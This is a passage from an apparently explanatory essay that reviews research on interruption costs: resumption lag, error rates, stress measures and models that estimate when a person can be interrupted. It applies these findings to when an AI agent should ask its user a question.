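An interruption can also make a budget memo worse without causing any identifiable mistake. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2014) had 54 students each outline and write three essays, one with interruptions during the outline, one with interruptions during the writing and one with none. The students answered questions from a US college admissions test and had 12 minutes for each phase, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Foroughi explained in Live Science's *Focus! Distractions Kill Both Time and Quality* that each interrupted essay had three interruptions, each a minute of maths problems, and that students got the lost time back. Two graders scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing which condition each came from.

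Interrupted essays scored about half a point lower, whether participants were interrupted while outlining or writing. ATD, an association for workplace trainers, reports that more than 90% of the participants did worse, so a few bad essays can't explain the drop in the average.

Students also wrote less when they were interrupted during the writing, averaging 282 words compared with 315 without interruptions, according to Memory Key, a website about memory research. At the uninterrupted rate of about 26 words a minute, the missing 33 words would take about 75 seconds to write, or 25 seconds per interruption. This estimate leaves out the drop in quality. Shorter essays can't fully explain that drop, because interruptions during the outline lowered scores without significantly reducing the number of words. Nobody measured how long the students would have needed to revise their essays back up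 to standard.

Interruptions also impair reading comprehension. In *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015) gave 24 students four-paragraph passages, one paragraph at a time, and in half of the passages put 15 seconds of maths between paragraphs. Students then answered questions that required them to connect ideas across the passage, such as what the author's attitude was. They averaged 9.0 out of 16 with interruptions and 10.8 without, and no student did better with interruptions.

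A second experiment, with 24 more students, added questions that students could answer from a single line of the passage. Interruptions made no difference to scores on those questions (6.46 correct against 6.50), but again lowered scores on questions about the whole passage. If the agent interrupts the employee while they are reading a contract, they may still remember the payment date but miss that two clauses conflict.

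In a third experiment, the screen went blank for 15 seconds before each interruption, and the harm disappeared. Students scored 5.63 with no interruption, 5.58 when the pause came before the interruption, and 4.54 when they were interrupted without a pause. They may have used the pause to finish making sense of the paragraph or to memorize where they were, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

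### Fast resumption and forced pauses

A pause after the interruption can also reduce errors. In *Recovering from an Interruption*, Brumby and colleagues (2013) interrupted people with mental arithmetic while they entered data in a fixed sequence. In the first experiment, participants who lost a lot of time if they made an error resumed more slowly and made fewer errors than those who lost little.

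People evidently have some control over how carefully they resume. But the larger penalty may also have made them more careful in other ways, so this result alone doesn't show that the extra seconds prevented the errors. The second experiment tested the delay directly. After each interruption, the software kept the data-entry task on screen but accepted no input for 10 seconds, and participants made significantly fewer errors when they resumed.

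Minimising the resumption lag alone is therefore risky. An employee who returns to the figures within one second may have remembered exactly where they were, or may have typed the first thing that came to mind. A designer who tests two kinds of agent notification and picks the one with the shorter lag could increase errors. C has to include both the lag and the errors.

### Why some studies find no extra errors

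Many experiments, including those by Monk and colleagues and by Hodgetts and Jones, have found that interruptions slow people down without causing more errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the displays in many of these studies gave people more cues about where they were in the task. Someone who has lost their place can then spend a second or two working it out from the screen, so the interruption makes them slower but not less accurate. The UNRAVEL screen has no such cues, so students had to rely on memory and were often wrong.

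The same distinction applies to the employee's figures. If the memo has a table with a row for each department, an empty eighth row shows where to continue. If the employee is adding the figures to a running total on a calculator, the display doesn't show whether the seventh has been added.

But the essay results suggest that an interruption can harm work even when it stays visible. Writers can usually see what they have written, yet the students' essays still got worse. A half-finished paragraph shows where to resume typing, but not the argument the writer was about to make. It is more useful to ask whether the screen shows everything the person needs to continue. It may for a table of figures, but a good part of the plan for an essay is in the writer's head.

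This makes other null results easier to explain. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports no overall harm to people's choices when they were interrupted while gathering information. The results suggest that participants remembered part of what they had seen and combined it with what they saw afterwards. People can forget a few details and still make the same choice if the remaining details favour the same option. In an email-answering experiment by Gloria Mark's group, interrupted people also made no more errors than uninterrupted people, and most of what a writer needs to answer an email stays in view.

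An average can also hide harm to some people. Foroughi (2016), in *Do Interruptions Affect Writing and Reading?*, reports that interruptions impaired recognition of what had been read among people with low working memory capacity, who can hold relatively little in mind at once. In some settings, interruptions reduce errors, for instance by breaking up a monotonous task when attention has started to drift.

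### Turning an error rate into minutes

An error rate can't be added to a resumption lag until both are in the same unit. The conversion needs the extra chance of a mistake and the time it takes to put the mistake right:

error cost = (p₁ − p₀) × R

Here p₁ is the chance of a mistake after an interruption, p₀ is the chance of the same mistake without one, and R is the average time to find and repair it. Subtracting p₀ excludes the mistakes people would have made without the agent's question.

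In the four-character experiment, p₁ was 5.8% and p₀ was 1.8%, a difference of 4 percentage points. If a missed step takes 10 minutes to find and fix, each interruption adds an average of 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, of fixing errors. That is eighty times the extra 0.3 seconds students took to resume. With the two-character interruption, the difference is 2.3 points and the average time added is about 14 seconds.

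This calculation needs the base error rate as well as a claim such as "interruptions triple errors." If a careful employee makes a given error once in a thousand steps, tripling that rate adds only 0.2 percentage points, so a 10-minute repair adds an average of 1.2 seconds to C.

The table below applies the formula to four kinds of work. Only the 4% comes from an experiment, and the other numbers are assumptions chosen to show how widely the result can vary.

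| What the user is doing | Extra chance of a mistake | Repair time | Error cost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a routine email | 0.5% | 1 minute | 0.3 seconds |
| Filling in a table with visible rows | 1% | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Following a short procedure from memory | 4% | 10 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Updating a live database by hand, from memory | 4% | 3 hours | 7 minutes 12 seconds |

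The last two rows have the same chance of a mistake and differ only in R. Much of R is usually the time before anyone understands what went wrong. A programmer who leaves out a bracket gets an error message within seconds, whereas a skipped line in a payroll may go unnoticed until someone complains about their pay. Repair times can also differ between repeating a step and skipping one. Saving a file twice does nothing, but paying a supplier twice means recovering the money. If the repair times differ a lot, each kind of slip needs its own probability and R, and the expected repair times can then be added.

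The formula also gives a way to judge a forced pause. A 10-second lockout takes 10 seconds whether or not the person would have made a mistake. If it prevented all the extra errors in the four-character experiment, it would save time overall once the average repair took more than 250 seconds (10 ÷ 0.04), or a little over four minutes. If it prevented only half of them, the average repair would have to take more than eight minutes. The lockout could make sense for the database update, but it would waste time for someone writing an email.

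If the employee notices the duplicated department while finding their place and deletes it before typing anything else, the resumption lag already includes the time spent on that repair, so R should not include it again.

This term is close to zero for much of what people do while an agent runs. Someone reading messages, tidying a document or working through a list with tick boxes can see where they are and easily fix any slip. The term can dominate C when the user is following steps in order, has no record of which are done and would not notice a mistake until much later. Unless the software marks each completed step, this applies to paying a batch of invoices by hand, changing settings on a series of servers and following a laboratory protocol. The formula is not useful for a nurse measuring out a drug, because the possible harm is to a patient and can't be expressed as minutes of repair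 time.

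## Measuring stress and effort

An interruption that causes no delay or mistakes can still strain the person. The employee may make up for the agent's question by working faster on the budget memo, and finish on time with no errors but more tired and annoyed than they would have been. To measure this part of C, researchers ask people how they felt, or check their saliva and heartbeat for signs of stress.

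### Working faster under more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager who returns from holiday to a full inbox. Each person used a fact sheet to answer three sets of 12 emails, such as a request for information about internships. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question they had to answer at once. The questions were about human resources in one of these sets, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people. The researchers varied the order of the sets so that practice would not favour any of them.

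After each set, participants filled in a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s that measures how demanding a task feels. They rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, as well as stress, which Mark and her co-authors had added. All ratings ran from 1 (low) to 20 (high).

| Average per person | No questions | Same topic | Different topic |
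|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, without answering time | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Mental workload | 10.02 | 10.83 | 11.50 |
| Stress | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Time pressure | 11.02 | 12.69 | 12.17 |
| Effort | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

People spent over two minutes less on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and their errors and politeness did not change reliably. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The paper suggests that people who expect to lose time to interruptions compensate by working faster and writing less, and that this causes the added stress.

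The researchers subtracted the time people spent answering the supervisor, so the time saved is smaller than it looks. With one question every two minutes, people answered about ten questions in a 20-minute set and saved about 15 seconds per question. Anyone who took longer than 15 seconds to pick up the phone, work out the number of hot dogs and reply still finished later than they would have without the questions.

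Interrupted people also wrote shorter emails. If time were proportional to word count, this would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 minutes saved with same-topic questions, and about 1 of the 2.2 minutes saved with unrelated ones. The true share is probably lower, because reading an email takes just as long when the reply is short. The error count included mistakes such as typos and misspelled names, so a correctly spelled but unhelpful reply would not have counted as an error.

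These results don't contradict the resumption lags in other experiments. As Mark and colleagues point out, people may have lost time straight after each question and made it up later. Each set lasted only about 20 minutes, and the researchers could not say whether people would get used to the interruptions over a longer period or become more stressed.

### Questions on the same topic

In the email experiment, people took about the same time with questions about their current work as with unrelated ones, and rated their stress slightly higher with the same-topic questions. Mental workload was a little lower with same-topic questions, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Office workers in the 2005 field study did describe such questions as helpful, but the email experiment gives an agent little reason to save its sales questions for when the employee is looking at sales figures.

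The time-zone question may therefore disturb an employee who is checking sales figures as much as one who is writing the budget memo. The experiment does not support assuming that an interruption is less disruptive just because it shares a topic with the task. But a shared topic can be a weak connection. For example, knowing how many people are in the department does not help anyone answer an email about internships. Mark and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which interruptions that matched the task very closely did help, so the time-zone question may be useful to an employee who is deciding which day a late sale belongs to.

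### Annoyance, anxiety and expecting to be interrupted

Answering extra questions adds work, which could be stressful in itself. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) separated this from the stress of being interrupted by giving everyone the same amount of work. Their 50 participants did a series of tasks that took about half a minute each, such as adding four-digit numbers or counting words in a table. Now and then a window appeared with a short news summary that needed a title, or a decision about whether to buy or sell some shares. Half of the participants got this window in the middle of a task, and the other half got it between tasks.

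People whose tasks were interrupted rated their annoyance at 11.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 25, and the others rated it at 7.3. The interrupted group's average was therefore 56% higher, although the paper's text gives 64%. The increase ranged from 31% for reading to 106% for counting, and the evidence was strongest for counting and mental addition. Participants also filled in an anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, before and after the session. Anxiety rose almost twice as much in the interrupted group (11.7 points) as in the other group (6.3 points), but the difference of 5.4 points is modest on a 60-point range and only borderline statistically significant.

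People took 3% to 27% longer on a task when the window interrupted it, but people interrupted in the email experiment worked faster. Half-minute tasks may be too short for people to catch up.

The interrupted group also made about twice as many errors, roughly two in every ten tasks instead of one. They made just as many errors on the tasks that the window had not interrupted as on those it had. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were keeping some attention free for the next interruption.

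If they are right, an agent that might ask a question at any moment could make the employee's work worse even if it never asks one. Because this harm would come from expecting a question, asking three questions instead of four might not reduce it. It might shrink if the employee knew that no question would come before three o'clock.

### Attention left on unfinished work

Interruptions can also affect how well people do the task that interrupts them. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, found that people have trouble moving their attention away from an unfinished task and do worse on the next one as a result. Leroy calls the attention that stays on the unfinished task "attention residue".

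*The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes an experiment in which Leroy gave 84 undergraduates a word task and then a set of CVs to assess. For some, the word task was impossible to finish. Leroy put half of the students under time pressure by telling them that others had struggled to succeed in the five minutes available. Between the two tasks, the students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those who were especially fast at recognising words from the first task were presumably still thinking about it.

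Students who had finished the word task under time pressure showed the least sign of this. In a second experiment with 78 undergraduates, those who had finished under time pressure also assessed the CVs better than those who had not finished or had finished without time pressure. Leroy's explanation is that finishing against a deadline gives people a stronger sense that the task is over. Waiting for the employee to finish a section of the memo may therefore not be enough to get their full attention.

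The main risk for an agent is a bad answer. An employee who is still thinking about the budget may misread the question and type "UTC" when the company uses Pacific time. The question then incurs C, and the report is still wrong. But Leroy's students switched between tasks that lasted minutes, so the effect on a ten-second reply could be much smaller.

Leroy and Glomb later proposed a remedy, the "ready-to-resume plan". Before turning to the interruption, people note where they left off and what remains to be done. According to the University of Washington, a minute is enough. That is reasonable before reviewing an agent's 20-page plan, but for the time-zone question, writing the note would take longer than answering.

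### Interruptions people welcome

Some interruptions leave people feeling better. Puranik, Koopman and Vough (2021), in *Excuse Me, Do You Have a Minute?*, studied unexpected interruptions by other people at work. Repeatedly switching tasks drained employees' energy and lowered their job satisfaction, but talking to the interrupter gave them a sense of belonging, which could cancel out the harm. In a later account of the study, Puranik and colleagues report that the benefit was larger for employees with control over when, where and how they worked.

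In *Daily synchronous work interruptions* (Toebben, Wehrt and colleagues, 2025), 108 employees kept diaries for two weeks about interruptions in person and by phone. Employees were more engaged in their work on days with more interruptions meant to help them, and did more to help colleagues on days with more interruptions meant to help the person interrupting. Both kinds were indirectly linked to higher job satisfaction, and neither was linked to mental exhaustion. The diaries can't show what caused what, since a good day at work may also make people more willing to see an interruption as help.

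An agent's question partly resembles the helpful kind of interruption, because the employee wants the sales report to be right. Toebben and colleagues also cite several studies in which interruptions relevant to a person's work were less unpleasant than irrelevant ones, or even beneficial, which is more encouraging than the email experiment. But much of the benefit in these studies comes from human company. A colleague may be grateful for the help and return the favour, and there is little reason to expect answering software to be as satisfying. The finding about control is easier to apply, because a designer can let the user decide when questions appear.

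Personality may matter too. In the email experiment, people who scored higher on openness to experience finished the interrupted emails faster, as did people with a greater need for structure. The researchers had expected a need for structure to make interruptions harder to handle. Together the two traits explained 14% of the variation in time. The researchers analyzed only how quickly people worked when interrupted, so people with these traits may also have been faster than others without interruptions.

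### When ratings and the body disagree

Ratings depend on how people interpret the scale and on what they are willing to admit, so some researchers also take physical measurements. These often lead to different conclusions.

In *Biological stress responses to multitasking and work interruptions*, Becker, Kaltenegger and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 186 people to six conditions. In one, people watched for certain pairs of letters while questions from an intelligence test kept interrupting them. The interruptions affected the level of salivary alpha-amylase, an enzyme that reflects the body's fast "fight or flight" response, but not the level of cortisol, a slower stress hormone. People did not report feeling more stressed.

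Kerr, Naegelin and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of acute work stress and appraisal on psychobiological stress responses*, set up a mock insurance office for 90 people and put two-thirds of them through a stressful interview for a promotion. Before the interview, half of those interviewed also got a stream of chat messages from a line manager asking for summaries of their work. Cortisol rose by 43% in the group that got the messages and by 22% in the group that had only the interview. However, the interrupted group started lower and also peaked lower, at 4.95 nanomoles per litre compared with 5.57, so the percentages don't show that interruptions doubled the stress response. The interrupted group's cortisol fell while the messages were arriving, and its members found the coming interview less threatening. Kerr and colleagues conclude that they could not clearly establish what effect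 the interruptions had.

In *Breaking the Flow* (2024), Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 programming students with pop-ups and with visitors to the room. The students rated the visitors 1.4 points more stressful than the pop-ups on a five-point scale. Yet their heart rate variability rose after a visit, which usually indicates less stress. Talking might be part of the reason, because heart rate variability also rose in Kerr and colleagues' control group while its members read aloud. The researchers attributed that rise to the effect of reading aloud on breathing.

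### Why stress has no price in minutes

A slip can go into C because we can time how long it takes to fix. We have no comparable measure for two and a half points of stress. Even percentages on these scales are partly arbitrary, because they depend on where the scale starts. Bailey and Konstan's annoyance scale starts at 1, and interrupted people rated their annoyance 56% higher on it. If the scale had started at 0, the same feelings would have produced ratings one point lower and a difference of 65%.

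The stress caused by a single question is also hard to estimate. In the email experiment, people gave one stress rating after about ten questions. Dividing the increase by ten assumes that every question was equally stressful, and nobody measured how long the stress lasted. The physical measures don't resolve this, because they are inconsistent with the ratings and with each other.

Leaving stress out counts it as zero, which can make a bad design look good. The supervisor's questions improved productivity by about 10% when measured only by time spent on the emails. People can often lose less time by taking on more stress, so a small time loss may only mean that they are working harder to keep up.

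The simplest defensible approach is to report stress separately from C. Suppose one version of an agent takes three minutes of an employee's time in an afternoon and leaves them with a stress rating of 8, while another takes four minutes and leaves them with a rating of 11. The first is better on both measures, so there is no need to convert stress into minutes. Researchers can also compare ways of delivering messages like this. Zaman, Wesley and colleagues (2019) recorded signs of stress in 63 office workers who received email either in batches or continually (*Stress and productivity patterns of interrupted, synergistic, and antagonistic office activities*).

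If the faster version is also the more stressful one, a designer can set a limit on stress. The agent may then ask whatever saves the most time, as long as users' average stress rating stays below, for example, 9. The experiments offer little guidance on where to set the limit, because Mark and her co-authors compared working without questions to working with one every two minutes, and most agents will ask at a rate somewhere in between.

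The remaining option is to ask people what they would give up to avoid an interruption, as some systems for predicting interruptibility do. The employee could say how many extra minutes they would spend on the memo to avoid answering a question in the middle of it. If they would accept up to three, the interruption as a whole is equivalent to three minutes of extra work. If the answering time, the resumption lag and the expected errors come to one minute, the other two represent the stress and annoyance. Adding all three minutes to the one already measured would count that minute twice.

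People may not know how much an interruption bothers them, and may be more generous with minutes their employer pays for. The answer also applies only to that person and that kind of work. Someone tidying a spreadsheet might not give up even ten seconds to avoid the same question.

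## Estimating whether a person can be interrupted

The employee might accept three extra minutes of work to avoid a question in the middle of the budget memo, but hardly mind the same question just after sending an email. An agent that uses one average value of C for both moments will ask too readily during the memo and too reluctantly after the email. Attention-aware notification systems estimate a person's interruptibility, or how little an interruption would disrupt them at that moment. Software can't observe concentration directly, so these systems infer it from signals such as typing, conversation and calendar entries.

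### The expected cost of interruption

The standard calculation comes from Microsoft Research. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, start with a list of states a computer user might be in, such as writing with concentration, browsing documents, sitting in a meeting or chatting. Interrupting has a different cost in each state. The system doesn't know which state the person is in, so it averages the costs, giving more weight to the likelier states:

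expected cost of interruption = Σ p(state | evidence) × cost of this interruption in that state

The probabilities come from a Bayesian network, which models how strongly some variables affect the probabilities of others. Its inputs include the person's appointments, the time of day, approaching deadlines, office sounds, the program in use, and keyboard and mouse activity.

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) got the costs from users by asking how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption in each state, and found that people were comfortable answering. Dividing the dollar amount by the value of a person's time converts it to minutes. All the numbers in the example below are invented, including the value of the employee's time, which is $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute.

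| State | Would pay to avoid a question | In minutes | Chance at 10:00 | Chance at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing with concentration | $2.00 | 4 | 70% | 10% |
| Doing light work | $0.50 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| Between tasks | $0.10 | 0.2 | 10% | 40% |

At 10:00 the employee is typing steadily, so the expected time lost to an interruption is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 3.0 minutes. By 10:20 they have sent an email and are switching between windows, and the same calculation gives about 1.0 minute.

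The cost also depends on how the interruption arrives. In one example from Horvitz and Apacible's system, a phone call had the highest expected cost and a small silent picture on the screen had the lowest. An agent can therefore reduce C by asking more quietly. The dollar values are hypothetical because nobody had to pay them. They cover the whole interruption, including lost time, errors and stress.

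Whether to interrupt depends on the benefit of an alert as well as its cost. People check their messages eventually, so an alert only saves the wait until they would have looked anyway. Horvitz and colleagues recommend alerting when that saving is worth more than the expected cost of interruption. Suppose each minute the agent waits costs the equivalent of 0.06 minutes of the employee's time, and the employee will look at the agent's window at 10:40 without prompting. An alert at 10:00 saves 40 minutes of waiting, worth 2.4 minutes of the employee's time, but the interruption costs 3.0 minutes, so the agent should wait. An alert at 10:20 saves 20 minutes of waiting, worth 1.2 minutes, and the cost has dropped to 1.0, so the agent should alert the employee then.

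The same paper extends the rule to alerts that contain several messages. The messages' values are added together, but the person is interrupted only once, and that interruption is somewhat more demanding than one for a single message. The sum can be too high if the messages repeat each other.

### Learning from one person's day

Horvitz and Apacible also built models that learn from recordings. They filmed office workers over the shoulder while software logged the workers' computer activity, their calendars, whether a microphone picked up conversation and whether they were facing the screen. The workers then watched the video and marked each point at which the cost of interrupting them changed between low, medium and high. The workers could also give each level a dollar value for each type of interruption.

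The paper reports detailed results for two people, with about five hours of recordings from each. The table shows how often a model identified the right level.

| Method | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Calendar only | 53% | 44% |
| Computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| All signals, including microphone and camera | 73% | 64% |
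| All signals, but trained on the other person | 32% | 28% |

These accuracies may overstate how well the model would do in everyday use. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and picked 15% of them at random for testing. The first person's level changed only 202 times, so it stayed the same for about a minute and a half on average. Most test slices therefore came from the middle of a stretch that also supplied training slices. A test on recordings from a different day would have been harder.

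The last row matters most for an agent with a new user. A model trained on one person and tested on the other did worse than always guessing the second person's most common level. Pooling data from three people gave 55% and 66%, but both of these people were among the three, so those results don't show how well a pooled model would work for a stranger. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a review of the field, describes a survey of phone users that also found differences between people. Some would not mind interruptions at work, while others would find them very disruptive.

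Another weakness is that the labels are people's opinions of their own interruptibility, which the researchers did not compare with resumption lags or errors. Even a perfectly accurate model would only predict these self-ratings, which can disagree with physical measures of stress. Labels also take effort to collect. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible (2004) built *BusyBody*, which occasionally asks users during a training period how interruptible they are. Users then don't have to review video, but each request interrupts them again.

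Calendars are easier to obtain, and many agents can already read them. *Coordinates* (2002) describes a Microsoft system that accounts for people skipping meetings. If an employee has an 80% chance of attending a meeting, and a question costs 5 minutes during the meeting and 1 minute otherwise, the expected cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 minutes. But a calendar contains little about the hours between meetings, and in Horvitz and Apacible's test, the calendar alone was no help for the first person.

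### Human observers and a microphone

For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) recorded 602 hours of audio and video in the offices of four senior university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted the administrators to rate their interruptibility from 1 (highly interruptible) to 5 (highly non-interruptible). They were present for 672 of these prompts, and 32% of their ratings were 5s.

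Forty observers, mostly students, then watched the 15 or 30 seconds before a request and guessed the rating. They were exactly right 30.7% of the time, compared with 29.4% for always answering 5. They were better at telling 5s from all other ratings, getting 76.9% right, compared with 70.6% for never guessing a 5. They judged people more interruptible than those people had rated themselves in about half of all cases, and less interruptible in only 19%. Confident observers were no more accurate than the rest.

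The best statistical model separated the 5s from other ratings with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for never predicting a 5. A model that used only whether anyone in the office was talking reached 75.9%. The sensors were simulated by people who watched the recordings and noted who was talking, typing or on the phone. When the researchers replaced the notes on talking with software that analysed the recordings' sound, the best accuracy was 76.9%, the same as the observers'.

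A model with these error rates can still be useful. Suppose a question takes up 4 minutes of a person's time at the 32% of moments rated 5, and 1 minute at all others. Questions asked at random moments would take an average of 1.96 minutes. If the best model is equally accurate for both kinds of moment, about 9% of the moments it approves will be rated 5, and questions asked at approved moments will take an average of 1.27 minutes. A perfect model would reduce the average to 1 minute, so the imperfect one achieves about 70% of the possible saving. However, it would also delay about 38% of questions, which has its own drawbacks.

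The researchers' labeling method probably helped the talk sensor. They counted the 54 requests that the administrators didn't answer as 5s, because nearly all came during a phone call or a visit. These requests make up a quarter of all the 5s. A talk sensor also can't detect someone concentrating in silence. The thirty most informative single signals in the study all concerned talking or the telephone, so an employee writing a memo alone might look completely free to be interrupted.

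Fogarty, Hudson and Lai (2004) later replaced the simulated sensors with real ones and showed that these could be accurate enough to drive such models. Fogarty and colleagues report that this follow-up covered ten office workers with more varied jobs. According to the abstract of a talk on this research, *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, an ordinary laptop with no added sensors can identify the worst moments to interrupt significantly better than human observers can.

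### A traffic light for colleagues

Predicting a rating is only useful if it reduces the harm from interruptions. *Reducing Interruptions at Work* (Züger, Corley and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest field test of this kind, in which 449 employees of one multinational company, in 12 countries, received a small desk lamp called FlowLight. The lamp was green when its owner was available, red when busy, pulsing red when very busy and yellow when away. Software set the colour from keyboard and mouse activity, calendar entries and Skype status. In one version, a person counted as busy when their recent activity was in the top 9% of their usual range, and as very busy when it was in the top 4%.

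In the main result, interruptions fell by 46%, from 4.1 to 2.2 per person per day, though the paper also gives the fall as 49%. These figures come from only 36 of the 449 participants, who logged their own interruptions for several days before and after the lamp arrived. There was no comparison group without lamps. Some of the fall may also have come from people tiring of logging, though the researchers sent reminders in both periods.

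The fall in interruptions may have had little to do with how accurately the software judged whether people could be interrupted. With the lamp installed, 47 participants were logged as available 47.0% of the time and as busy or very busy 13.8% of the time. The lamp was therefore red for about 23% of the time they were not away. If interruptions had been spread evenly over that time, preventing every interruption while the lamp was red would have cut the total by only about 23%. The actual fall was larger, so colleagues must have held back at other times too, unless most interruptions used to come at busy moments. One survey respondent wrote that team members now thought more about whether an interruption was necessary. The researchers also changed the algorithm twice during the study and found no significant difference in the results.

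In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that the lamp showed their availability accurately, but 64% described situations in which it was wrong. It could stay green while a programmer was debugging or someone was thinking hard without touching the keyboard, and turn red during routine email. Züger and colleagues expected that knowing which program was in use would help, but privacy constraints kept them from collecting this information. They recorded how many keys people pressed but not which ones. Even so, 14% of respondents felt exposed at times, and a participant in the separate interviews worried that a yellow lamp would make colleagues think they were not working.

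FlowLight also left the decision to interrupt to a person. A colleague who saw a red lamp could still interrupt if the matter was urgent, and participants said this happened. An agent that uses the same estimate needs its own way to judge urgency.

### Smart glasses

Recent systems collect much richer evidence. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMemAssist*, built smart glasses that use a camera and microphone to estimate what the wearer currently has in mind. The system keeps a list of up to seven things the wearer has recently seen or heard, which fade over 30 seconds. A language model writes possible spoken reminders, such as "You might need more utensils for all guests", and a separate formula scores each one:

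utility = (0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance) − (displacement cost + interference cost)

Displacement cost is the value of whatever the reminder would push out of the wearer's memory. Interference cost is higher when the reminder has little to do with other things the wearer has just heard. The score is the reminder's value minus these two costs. The system speaks at once if the score is above 0.75, drops the reminder if the score is zero or less, and otherwise holds it and checks again later. For example, a reminder with importance and relevance of 0.9 has a value of 0.9. If the two costs total 0.1, the score is 0.8 and the wearer hears the reminder immediately. If they total 0.5 because the wearer is counting eggs, the score is 0.4 and the reminder waits.

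Twelve engineers and scientists tried the glasses while doing short tasks such as laying a table and packing for a trip. For half of the tasks, they used a simpler system in which a language model received the same observations, was told to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and decided for itself when to speak.

| | ProMemAssist | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders spoken | 130 | 332 |
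| Positive responses | 32 (24.6%) | 31 (9.3%) |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.32 | 3.14 |
| Rated as interrupting (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 5.18 |

ProMemAssist got one more positive response than the system it was compared with, while sending 202 fewer reminders. This is a real advantage, but it could come from sending fewer reminders rather than choosing better moments. ProMemAssist dropped 57 reminders and held back only 31. Participants did not rate its timing as significantly better, and their ratings of how interrupting the two systems were did not differ significantly either. Of ten ratings, only frustration showed a significant difference, and with ten comparisons, one could easily be significant by chance.

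The scores also have no unit, so a displacement cost of 0.3 can't go into C, whereas Horvitz and Apacible's dollar costs can be converted into minutes. The researchers chose the weights and the threshold by hand, and they describe the memory model as a simplified approximation. Wearers couldn't correct it. According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of such devices, wearers could ignore suggestions but couldn't change how often they appeared or what they covered.

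Other glasses try to detect when the wearer needs help, not whether the wearer can be interrupted. *Pro²Assist* (2026) uses head movement and changes in the camera image to identify likely moments for help during a multi-step procedure. Its developers tested it on recorded data and on working glasses, and their laboratory, Columbia ICSL, reports a user study with 20 people. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests whether a model can decide when to remind someone of something from their past. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the right memory at the right time, but only 38% without help on timing. Even a relevant reminder can come when the wearer is too busy to hear it.

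Smart glasses record everyone nearby as well as the wearer, so they intrude on privacy more than counting keystrokes does. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) warns that a badly timed prompt from the glasses can also expose private information about the wearer's situation.

### Coding agents

For agents that write software, most of this is still a proposal. In *The future of agentic coding is focus*, Google Labs, Google's experimental products group, describes a future "situationally aware" agent that would follow both the product and the developer's work, then choose whether to notify the developer, ask a question, draft a piece of work, or stay silent. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) gives the formula for this choice. The agent picks the action with the highest expected usefulness to the developer after subtracting the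 cost of interrupting them.

In one example, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its software interface in two weeks. The agent stays silent while the developer deals with an unrelated emergency, then speaks up once the developer starts changing the checkout code that depends on the old version.

Bui and Evangelopoulos suggest estimating the cost of interrupting a developer from a combination of signals, such as idle time, editing pace, running tests, calendar status and how often the developer has recently dismissed messages. They have not tested this, and their paper presents no measured results. They also compared five coding agents already in use and found no public documentation that any of them calculated a meaningful interruption cost, though the companies may do so without publishing it.

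Some evidence supports simpler methods. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a 2025 experiment by Al Awad and colleagues in which software learned from feedback how long to delay its code suggestions. The share that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. As with ProMemAssist, a higher acceptance rate doesn't by itself show better timing, because the rate can also rise when software shows fewer suggestions.

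The proposed agent would need to monitor far more than the code. A log of when a developer types, pauses and ignores messages would help predict whether the developer can be interrupted, but a manager could also use it to judge the developer's performance. Bui and Evangelopoulos would therefore keep private each developer's tolerance for interruptions and which messages they have dismissed, but let the team see the failing tests or linked files a message is based on.

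An agent without this access may see only its own session. Even the "computer activity only" model in Horvitz and Apacible's study used data from every program on the computer, so its accuracy of 60% to 64% doesn't indicate how accurate such an agent could be. If the employee hasn't typed anything to the agent for ten minutes, they may be absorbed in the memo, on the phone or at lunch. The agent can't tell which, and an interruption would be much more disruptive in some of these cases than in others.

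With so little evidence, the agent can do little better than assume that an interruption will be as disruptive as the average one for that user and time of day, unless the user lets it read a calendar or sets a status manually. A manual status is reliable only while it is recent. In the FlowLight survey, 46% of respondents said they rarely or never changed their status, so "available" may only mean that the person was free when they set it.

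## Choosing when a question arrives

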